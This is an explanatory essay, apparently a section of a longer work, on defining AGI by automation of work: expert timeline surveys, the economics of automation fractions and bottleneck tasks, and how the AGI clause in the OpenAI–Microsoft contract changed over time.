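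On these figures, machines would go from about a fifth of paid tasks to nine-tenths by 2043, then take another 25 years to reach 99%. Someone who defines AGI as "most" paid tasks would expect it by 2028 at the latest, and someone who requires 99% would expect it around 2068, so they could disagree by forty years about AGI even if they agreed completely about the technology. People at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the other respondents and were more certain of them.

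The best-known forecasts come from a series of surveys that began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from autumn 2023, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The series kept Müller and Bostrom's term, HLMI, but raised the threshold considerably, defining it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Müller and Bostrom had required machines only to match a typical human in "most human professions", with no condition on cost.

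Some respondents instead answered a question about full automation of labor, which arrives when all occupations are "fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when people could build machines that do it unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents to both questions were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

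Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how likely that person thought the event was by any given year. They then averaged the curves and found the year when the average reached 50%. If three people put the chance by 2050 at 90%, 60% and 15%, the average is 55%, so the group's 50% date falls before 2050. This is not the middle respondent's date, although people often call it a median.

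The forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, based on 1,714 answers, and of full automation of labor by 2116, based on 774. The table also includes the earlier surveys and a later one that researchers answered in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. The 2016 survey's date for full automation is converted from the "122 years from now" in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

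| Year of survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | Not covered here |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The expected wait for full automation shrank by less than half in that second period.

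### Seventy years between two questions

The two dates are hard to reconcile. If every job consists of tasks, then machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job better and more cheaply. In any given year, full automation of labor should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI:

P(full automation by year *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by year *t*)

The combined forecasts reverse this order, and the 50% dates were more than sixty years apart in all three surveys. In 2016, most respondents got the HLMI question and a smaller group got the labor question, so no individual had to notice the conflict.

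Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap. If both questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by how the question is asked. But they list several differences between the questions that might have mattered.

Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who expected a war or an economic collapse could therefore reasonably give a later date for full automation. But respondents would have to expect a lot of disruption for this to explain the seventy-year gap.

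The question about labor also came at the end of a series. Respondents first said when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. This order could easily have affected their answers, because people who have just thought of the hardest job to automate may have it in mind when asked about "all occupations", whereas they can answer a question about "every task" without thinking of a specific one.

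People may also have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not tasks, though their examples of the last jobs to be automated count somewhat against this. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, much of which is physical, had 56, and management had 49. If manual work had been the main reason for the late dates, more people would probably have named jobs such as electrician and plumber.

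Respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to. Professional readers of the survey have made this mistake, which is some indirect evidence that respondents did too. Sarma and colleagues tell policymakers that full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question explicitly excludes deployment. A researcher answering a long questionnaire could easily make the same mistake.

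Finally, if a job is more than its tasks, the two questions describe different events, and it is consistent to forecast a later date for jobs. It would be strange, though not impossible, for machines to take another seventy years to manage this extra part of a job once they could do everything else.

Another result suggests that respondents didn't take "every task" very literally. The same survey asked about 39 specific tasks, and the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics was 27 years, or about 2050. That is three years after the 50% date for machines that beat people at everything. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still not solve that problem. But respondents don't seem to have based their date for "every task" on the hardest tasks they could think of.

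The form of the question greatly affected the forecasts, even when the definition stayed the same. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues weighted the two equally because they did not know which was more accurate. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but that shift is still informative because both surveys used both forms.

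AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead combines the 2023 answers about tasks with those about occupations. This makes sense if the gap between them is a framing effect, because each question then measures the same belief with some bias. But if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date isn't a forecast of either.

Better wording would not remove all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. But it is hard to tell how much they disagree about AI until they answer the same question.

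### A demanding definition and a frozen one

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, uses one of the more demanding definitions. In its April and May 2026 survey, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting events.

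Without the assumption that AGI will come at all, the experts' 50% date would be later than 2050. An 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, give roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). This figure is only approximate, because the medians of the two answers may not describe any one expert.

The superforecasters' date happens to match the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, but the two forecasts are about different events. HLMI has to do physical work and be cheap. The institute's AGI can cost any amount and doesn't have to do physical work such as roofing, but it has to outperform nearly all the best lawyers, engineers and accountants at their own jobs.

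The same forecasters expect much narrower achievements far sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also reports when they think an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. So the median expert expects AI to reach this level about twenty years before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. The two forecasts are consistent, since programming is one occupation and eight hours is a short project.

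On Metaculus, a website where people submit and update forecasts, a question about the first "weakly general AI" has a much earlier date. In July 2026 it stood at 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 forecasters. The question, which dates from 2020, doesn't mention jobs at all. It requires a single system that can:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots;
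- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

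The system also has to be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report on its progress in the game. This rules out four separate programs packaged together, which Nilsson's fraction would have allowed.

Some of these criteria are now hard to check. No program had won the Loebner silver prize by 2013, according to MIRI, and the competition has since stopped, so someone has to decide what would have won it. GPT-4.5 passed for human in five-minute conversations, but it isn't clear that this would have satisfied the Loebner judges. School mathematics is no longer much of a challenge for the leading models, but the criterion also requires that their training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. That would be hard to show, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. Meeting the Atari condition depends partly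 on whether anyone chooses to train a general system on a video game from the 1980s.

The question could therefore stay open for years after most people have stopped caring about the answer, or a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most office jobs. A forecaster would learn little about employment from either outcome.

There is still a good reason to leave the criteria unchanged. A forecast from 2020 and one from 2026 are about the same event, so a change in the date reflects a change in what people expect. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of 2025, forecasts based on Metaculus's weak and strong criteria for AGI had fallen from fifty years away to five, even where the criteria included robotics. Nobody can compare Müller and Bostrom's survey with later ones in this way, because both the meaning of HLMI and the people answering changed. Fixed terms also matter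 in bets. In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and neither could fairly change the rules halfway through.

Forecasters can keep an old question open and ask a better one alongside it. Metaculus, for example, also has a more demanding question about the first "general AI system", for which the forecast was October 2032 as of July 2026. In 2013, MIRI favoured Nilsson's employment test but said it expected to choose a new working definition within twenty years, as AGI drew nearer. Lists of jobs also go out of date, as Nilsson recognised with his example of buggy whips, and newer thresholds tied to the jobs of 2025 will have the same problem.

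## Farm mechanisation and the problem of measuring "most work"

In 1800, about three-quarters of American workers were in farming, so a definition of AGI as a machine that could do "most economically valuable work" would mainly have described farm work. Machines now do most of that work, but people don't consider them AGI.

*U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (Weiss, 1992) estimates that 74.4% of the American labour force worked in farming in 1800, or 1.274 million of 1.712 million people. Stanley Lebergott had earlier estimated 83.3%. Weiss's estimate is lower partly because Weiss thinks fewer of the enslaved people in rural areas worked in farming. By 2022, farms provided 2.6 million jobs, or 1.2% of the American total, according to *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel, 2023).

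The modern share depends on what counts as farming. Including related industries raises it to 10.4%, but more than half of those jobs are in restaurants and bars. The international statistics that Our World in Data uses classify people by industry rather than occupation, so a farm's accountant counts as an agricultural worker and a mechanic in a tractor factory doesn't. By any of these figures, farming has gone from most of the country's work to a small part of it.

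To compute an automation fraction, one multiplies each kind of work's weight in the basket by the share of it that machines can do, and adds up the results:

automation fraction = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Here *w* is the weight, *c* is the share machines can do, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose machines can do 90% of farm work and nothing else. By Weiss's figure, they can do 0.744 × 0.9, or 67%, of the work of 1800. On the 2022 basket, they can do 0.012 × 0.9, or about 1%. That is probably too high, because the people who still work on farms mostly do what the machines can't.

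The 1800 basket also shows a problem with counting only paid work. Weiss's labour force includes enslaved people aged ten and over. Their work was valuable to the people who sold the crops, but a basket weighted by wages would leave it out.

### Togelius's objection

Togelius (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that this is a problem for the charter's definition. If a technology outperforms people at most valuable work, he argues, that work will stop being so valuable and people will find other things to do. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that so few people would farm, or that many would be management consultants, rheumatologists or software developers.

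He also imagines taking a language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It couldn't milk the cows or harvest the wheat, and an economy where most people do such work can support only a few advisers. Today's models are mostly good at work that became valuable fairly recently. He concludes that the economic definition is relative to "a particular time and culture", and that AGI is a useless concept anyway.

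Togelius is right that the value of work depends on the time and place. He also argues that it seems preposterous to say a technology would be better than us at whatever work we invent in response to it, because people have always found new work before. But earlier machines, such as the tractor, could each do only a few things and couldn't learn new jobs as people can. A system that could, which is what Nilsson wanted from his teachable machines, could take up the new work at the same time as people did. The history of farming doesn't show whether anyone will build such a system.

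AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues more cautiously that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that the jobs of the future will be radically different. Both claims could be true even if AI eventually learned to do most of those future jobs too.

### This year's work or next century's

One reply to Togelius is to fix the base year. Risk forecasters commonly use a threshold of over 90% of the economic roles of 2025, so jobs that appear later don't affect whether a system meets it. The high percentage also rules out farm machinery, which could have passed a threshold of "most" of the work of 1800 by itself but could not have reached 90%, because farming was at most 83% of that work even on Lebergott's figures.

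The opposite reply is to require that AI could still do most work after the economy has adjusted. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most natural reading of OpenAI's definition. More than half of people in England once worked in agriculture, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform people at most valuable work today. On this reading, income from AI would make up more than half of GDP, and income from human labour much less than half.

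A commenter called robo disagreed, giving the example of someone in 1800 who tries to predict how important mechanised farming will be by asking what share of the 2025 economy it makes up. The share is tiny, as it is for top hats, so the person concludes that neither will matter much. Robo also worried about a future where AI does all remote work for almost nothing while human manual labour is still valuable. The adjusted economy might then consist mostly of manual work, and AI would fail the test despite having transformed everything else.

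ParrotRobot replied that people in that future wouldn't say they had AGI, because AI couldn't do most of the work they knew about. With a fixed basket, however, ordinary software might gradually automate half of today's tasks over fifty years without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

ParrotRobot's version is the better test of generality, since narrow machines tend to fail at new work. But it's hard to use as a warning, because nobody can apply it until the economy has adjusted, which could take decades. A fixed basket is more useful to someone who wants to know how much of today's work is about to change.

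Even with the year fixed, what AI could do may differ from what it does. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers AI that could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely, but adds that there might not be enough computing power to automate them all at once.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* similarly defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and calls the time between that point and AI actually doing even half of them the "diffusion gap". Readers still confused AI being able to do the jobs with AI doing them. When the blog gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, one reader offered a bet on whether employment in "knowledge" fields would be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader could win that bet even if AGI had arrived by then. Another question in the comments was whether plumbers do knowledge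 work, given how much they have to know.

### Heads, wages or whole jobs

Even with the year fixed, the fraction of work a system can do depends on how the work is weighted. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three occupations, and a system can do some of the tasks in each.

| Occupation | Workers | Wage | Total wages | Share of tasks the system can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 60 | 1 | 60 | 90% |
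| Engineers | 30 | 2 | 60 | 40% |
| Managers | 10 | 6 | 60 | 10% |

By headcount, the system can do the work of 54 clerks, 12 engineers and one manager, or 67% of the 100 workers. By wages, it can do clerks' work worth 54, engineers' work worth 24 and managers' work worth 6, which is 84 out of 180, or 47%. By whole occupations, it can do none, because it can't do every task in any of them.

So the system can do "most" work by headcount but not by wages. The count of whole occupations also depends heavily on the threshold for calling an occupation automated. If the threshold is being able to do 90% of its tasks, the clerks qualify, and the share of workers in automated occupations rises from zero to 60%.

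Each measure suits a different question. Headcount shows how many livelihoods are at stake. Wages roughly indicate what buyers think the work is worth, and OpenAI chose the occupations in GDPval partly by their total wages. Counting whole occupations comes closest to measuring whether an employer could do without people altogether, but it understates this system's importance. The system could let six clerks do the work of sixty if the economy needs no more clerical work than before and an employer can combine the remaining tasks into full-time jobs.

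Real figures for farming differ in the same way. The US Department of Agriculture reports that activities that supply farms accounted for 1.28% of private-sector jobs, nearly one and a half times the 0.88% in agriculture, forestry and fishing. But pay in those supply activities came to $118.7 billion, nearly three times the $40 billion that farms and ranches paid their employees.

Another drawback of wage weights is that machines can change wages. If competition from the system halves the clerks' wage, total wages fall from 180 to 150 and the part the system can do falls from 84 to 57. The automation fraction drops from 47% to 38%, although the system can do exactly what it could before. This is a small example of Togelius's objection, and using wages from a fixed base year would prevent it.

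### What happens when a task gets cheaper

When machines make a kind of work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task replaces another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to other tasks, people use about σ% more of it relative to those tasks.

In a standard model where σ is constant, spending on each task is proportional to

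*a* · *p*^(1−σ)

where *p* is the task's price and *a* sets its initial weight. Suppose there are two tasks, each starting with a price of 1 and half of all spending, and machines make the first a hundred times cheaper.

- If σ = 0.5, the first task's term falls from 1 to 0.01^0.5, or 0.1. Its share of spending is 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%. People use ten times as much of it relative to the other task, but at a hundredth of the price.
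- If σ = 2, its term rises to 0.01^(−1), or 100. Its share is 100 out of 101, or 99%, because people use ten thousand times as much of it relative to the other task.
- If σ = 1, its share stays at 50%.

The machine is equally good in all three cases, but after it arrives its work could be 9% of the economy or 99%, depending on what people want and how the parts of production fit together. Togelius's claim that automated work will "cease to be so economically valuable" therefore holds for total spending when σ is below 1, but not when it is above 1. Records of what clients order on freelance sites such as Upwork may help show which case applies to particular kinds of work.

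This is a problem for ParrotRobot's income test, which equates, in a simple model, AI earning more than half of GDP with AI doing more than half of all tasks. The two are equivalent if σ = 1. If σ = 0.5, an AI that did half of all tasks very cheaply would earn much less than half of all income, so it might fail the test.

The case where σ is below 1 also explains Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. In the example, the second task goes from 50% of spending to 91% even though the way it is done hasn't changed. The usual illustration is a string quartet, which takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians could earn more in industries where productivity has grown, so orchestras have to pay them more, and concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want concerts, a growing share of their spending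 goes to work that hasn't become more productive.

Farming seems to be an example of the opposite. According to USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*, American farms produced about 0.8% of GDP in 2023, while households spent 12.9% of their budgets on food in 2024. Most of what people pay for food now goes to processing, selling and serving it. Cheap farm work only partly explains farming's small share of GDP, because people also tend to spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, which the formula above doesn't include.

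### Why the last few percent can matter most

Baumol's disease also limits how much automation can increase production. The table shows the factor by which output can grow in an economy with many equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, if machines can do some of the tasks in unlimited amounts for free. In the middle column, people do the same amount of the remaining work as before. In the last column, everyone whose task was automated moves to the remaining ones.

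| Share of tasks machines do | Remaining work unchanged | Everyone moves to the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If the remaining work is unchanged, automating the first 90% of tasks raises output at most tenfold, which would still be an enormous increase. Automating the next 9% raises the limit another tenfold, and automating the last 1% removes it. In this model, an economy with 90% of its tasks automated is therefore very different from one with 99% automated, even though the percentages look similar.

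As long as only people can do some tasks, nearly all spending goes to those tasks, because everything else is almost free. Once machines can do them too, people have nothing scarce to sell that machines can't supply.

ParrotRobot mentions a rule of thumb that seems to conflict with this: an improvement in one industry raises the whole economy's productivity in proportion to that industry's revenues. The rule is a good guide for small improvements, but large changes alter the industries' shares of the economy. The 0.8% figure doesn't mean that America would be only 0.8% poorer if it lost all its farms.

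Economists who model growth disagree about how long the remaining tasks would limit it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models in which such bottlenecks limit growth, including one by Philippe Aghion and colleagues where hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded even if AI replaces people in producing ideas. It also describes a model where growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

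*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about income. In its model, machines get better at the tasks they already do, which shrinks the share of income that goes to their owners through Baumol's disease. Machines also take over new tasks, which raises that share. The second effect is larger even when tasks are hard to substitute for each other, so Baumol's disease limits the owners' share only if there are tasks that machines don't take over.

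It isn't clear which tasks would be automated last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes it easier to produce an answer or a design, checking becomes the scarce work, and value moves to people who can verify the output and take responsibility if it's wrong. Others expect physical work to be automated last. These predictions come from models, and each depends on an assumption about what will remain difficult for machines.

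### Restrepo's two kinds of work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, works out what would happen if no such tasks were left. He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work using computing power. Each kind of work takes a finite, though possibly very large, amount of computing power. He includes physical work, assuming that computers can control the necessary machines.

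He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless it gets more bottleneck work or the value of an extra unit of that work rises without limit. His examples include feeding people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the economy keeps growing, without its price rising excessively. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judging legal cases as examples, but says the boundary will depend on what people in the future want.

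Restrepo shows that if compute keeps growing without limit, machines eventually work on every bottleneck task, though people may work on some alongside them. If people kept one bottleneck task to themselves, machines would produce more and more of everything else while the amount of that task stayed the same, so moving compute into it would eventually become worthwhile. This argument doesn't apply to supplementary work, some of which people might keep indefinitely.

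After that, a worker's pay depends on how much compute it would take to replace them. If replacing an hour of someone's work uses compute that could otherwise produce $40 of output, nobody has a reason to pay more than $40 for the hour. Wages stay above zero, and in the basic model total wages are higher than before AGI. But wages stop growing while the economy continues to grow, so labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

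A worker's last task matters especially if progress depends on better algorithms and compute is plentiful. If a worker has three tasks and machines learn them one at a time, the worker can move to the remaining tasks after losing the first or second, and their wage may rise or fall. Once machines learn the third, the wage always drops to the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, because until then the worker's skill was the only way to get something the economy needed. The worker could therefore be paid more than ever when machines do two of the three tasks, and much less soon afterwards. If compute is scarce, the transition is gradual.

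The model also suggests how large the gap can be between the work AI can do and the work it actually does. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in early 2023, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The figure for computers is now too low, but if AI needed as much compute as a brain, the computers of early 2023 could have done the work of only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Under Restrepo's definition, AGI could have existed then while doing a negligible share of the world's work.

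*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) objects that some physical tasks may be bottlenecks that machines can never do. One such task would keep human labour essential, however much compute there was. If compute were limited, a task that merely took a very large amount of compute to automate would have the same effect. The argument is valid, but an economy where machines can't do an essential task doesn't have AGI in Restrepo's sense. The objection therefore questions whether his definition will ever be met, rather than his reasoning.

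If Restrepo is right, the two replies to Togelius could lead to opposite answers. He thinks much of today's work may be supplementary. People might then keep doing it while compute goes to new problems such as fusion energy or defending against asteroids, and a count of the 2025 jobs that AI was actually doing might be low. But nearly all income would go to the owners of compute, so the same economy would easily pass ParrotRobot's test.

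### Whether it is enough to specify everything

An automation fraction can still be meaningful. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same difficulty, since people stop buying some things and start buying others, and they deal with it by stating which basket they priced and when. A definition of AGI could similarly require that AI be able to do 90% of the paid tasks of 2025, weighted by hours, as well as the typical worker who does them. It would be relative to a time and culture, as Togelius says, but two people could agree on what would meet it. His objection is much stronger against the charter, which gives no year and no weights.

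A definition also needs a condition on breadth. Sarma and colleagues add one to the charter's test by requiring the work to span "a wide range of domains". That phrase is vague, but it would disqualify the combine harvester even if work is measured by the 1800 basket.

Specifying everything doesn't settle which specification is best. In the example with the clerks, 67%, 47% and none are all correct, so anyone who chooses between them after testing the system can pick the answer they want. Evaluators need to choose the weights before the test, according to what they want to know.

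People who define AGI by work because they care about its economic effects face a more serious problem. They can't predict those effects even from a precise automation fraction. If machines can do 90% of tasks, the effects depend on whether the other 10% are bottlenecks and how easily people can do without them, and nobody knows either for the economy as a whole. Anyone who reports such a fraction should therefore also list the tasks the system can't do.

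Computing the fraction on both a fixed basket and the current year's basket would also help. For farm machinery, the two results were 67% and about 1%. If AI followed the same pattern, the fixed-basket fraction would rise while the current-year fraction stayed low, as people moved to work that AI couldn't do. If AI learned new work as quickly as people invented it, both fractions would rise.

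## OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague for anyone to compute an automation fraction from it. In 2019 the company signed a contract with Microsoft that used nearly the same definition to decide when Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end. According to press reports of leaked documents, the two companies added a profit threshold in 2023. They announced a panel of experts in 2025, and in April 2026 they stopped making payments depend on AGI. The companies announced most of these changes themselves.

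### From a mission to a contract

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI and makes a promise that depends on the definition. If a project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

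In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that could raise money from investors but capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. It expected to set lower caps for later investors. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company. OpenAI hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn these returns.

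Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said that building a product would distract it from research, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

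The announcement described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert and master more fields than any one person. Such a system could win prizes in chemistry and mathematics and still be unable to do most paid work, because so much of it is physical.

The contract itself stayed closer to the charter. It became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the charter's plural "systems", the singular "system" would exclude a collection of specialised programs, though it isn't clear that anyone intended that.

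### Who would decide

In November 2023, VentureBeat reported that, according to OpenAI's website, the nonprofit's six-member board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Three of the members were Brockman, the chief executive Sam Altman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI was trying to have most board members hold no shares in the company, which Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, saw as a safeguard. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, found it unusual for a board to decide something so specific. He saw no legal obstacle, but he thought Microsoft's commercial interests could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission and lead to a "big dispute".

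*OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI as soon as possible, because it would regain control of its technology. Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to slow the process down. OpenAI's own board would judge whether AGI had arrived. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that some Microsoft executives had doubted the clause but agreed to it anyway. Microsoft could have accused OpenAI of bad faith in court, but the case might have taken years, and a judge would presumably have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" means.

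OpenAI also had reason to delay declaring AGI, because a declaration that cut Microsoft off would have upset the company it was counting on for money and computers. Altman said in 2023 that he hoped Microsoft would keep investing, since there was "a long way to go" to AGI and training was hugely expensive.

### The $100 billion threshold

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The documents described an undisclosed 2023 agreement with Microsoft under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

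The figure evidently comes from the caps on investors' returns. It is quite a sensible way to settle when Microsoft should lose its rights, since Microsoft would keep them until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were owed. But we can infer little from it about what the technology can do.

Other outlets' summaries of the report differed. Slashdot's headline, *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*, suggests profit had replaced work as the test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes two conditions, that the systems outperform people at most commercially valuable work and that they generate the returns. The wording Willison quotes fits The Decoder's version better. If OpenAI achieves AGI "only when" its systems can make the money, profit is necessary but may not be enough.

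The threshold gave Microsoft considerable protection against an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI projected revenue of $4 billion for 2024 and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. If it then made a profit of $10 billion a year, its profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2038. However, the quoted wording requires only the ability to generate the profits. Long before it made that much money, OpenAI might have used a sales forecast to argue that its systems had this ability, and Microsoft might have disputed the forecast.

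### Why profit is a poor test

An AI that can make television dramas but can't do anything else, such as fill in a tax return, could still earn $100 billion in total profit. If it had 500 million subscribers who each paid $10 a month, it would bring in $60 billion a year. If a fifth of that were profit, it would make $12 billion a year and pass $100 billion in a little over eight years.

Suppose a system could do 90% of all paid tasks as well as a typical worker, but three competitors had systems just as good. Each company would cut its price to win customers until the price barely covered the cost of computing. The systems would do work that used to cost trillions of dollars, but customers would get nearly all the benefit, and no company would get anywhere near $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's charter also commits it to using its influence over AGI for the benefit of all. If it did so by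 selling AGI cheaply, it would take longer to meet the definition in its contract.

In some of these cases the system could still count as AGI, because the definition requires only the "ability" to make the profit. A company that chooses to sell its system cheaply could argue that it would have made $100 billion at a higher price. That argument fails if the company has three equal competitors, because its customers would leave when it raised the price. The same system could therefore count as AGI while it had no equal and stop counting once competitors caught up.

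If the agreement also kept the work condition, the drama machine would not qualify, because it can't do most valuable work, and the cheap general system still wouldn't qualify. Adding a profit condition to the charter's definition can only make AGI harder to reach, which suited Microsoft.

### A panel of experts

In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". His doubts about it as a single threshold go back to at least February 2023, when an OpenAI blog post described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". If that is right, a contract that lasts until AGI has no natural end date.

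OpenAI was then trying to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, which the nonprofit would still control. The forum thread *Can some business person give us a summary on PBCs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the caps made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many. Investors would hold ordinary shares instead. With no maximum profit for the early investors, the reported $100 billion threshold would lose its basis.

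The change needed Microsoft's approval, and OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't complete it by the end of the year. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to bargain. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Several terms still depended on AGI, though not all of them on the panel:

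- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, although it would spread the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property until AGI. Until then, its Azure cloud service would also be the only one to offer OpenAI's models to software developers through an API, a connection that lets other programs use them.
- Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
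- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even if OpenAI reached AGI before then.

The original deal gave Microsoft rights only to technology that fell short of AGI, so its continued access to models after AGI was a large change. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A declaration of AGI would still have saved OpenAI money, but it would no longer have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best models.

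The announcement gave the panel no definition of AGI to apply. TechRadar said the deal turned AGI into "a formal, technical milestone", but noted that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide. Until this was settled, AGI would mean whatever the panel judged it to be. The panel also had no stated power to act unless OpenAI declared AGI, so it could reject a declaration that came too early but could do nothing about one that came too late, which again suited Microsoft.

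That autumn, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, described a different goal, which was to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The Decoder objected that this would let Altman choose any performance goal he liked. An AI researcher is easier to picture than AGI, and the charter's definition of AGI is vague. But OpenAI wrote that definition years in advance, whereas if it waits until 2028 to define an AI researcher, it can choose a definition it has already met.

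### The amended deal of April 2026

On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies said in a joint statement about their contract that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". They did not repeat the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether any form of the profit threshold had survived OpenAI's restructuring.

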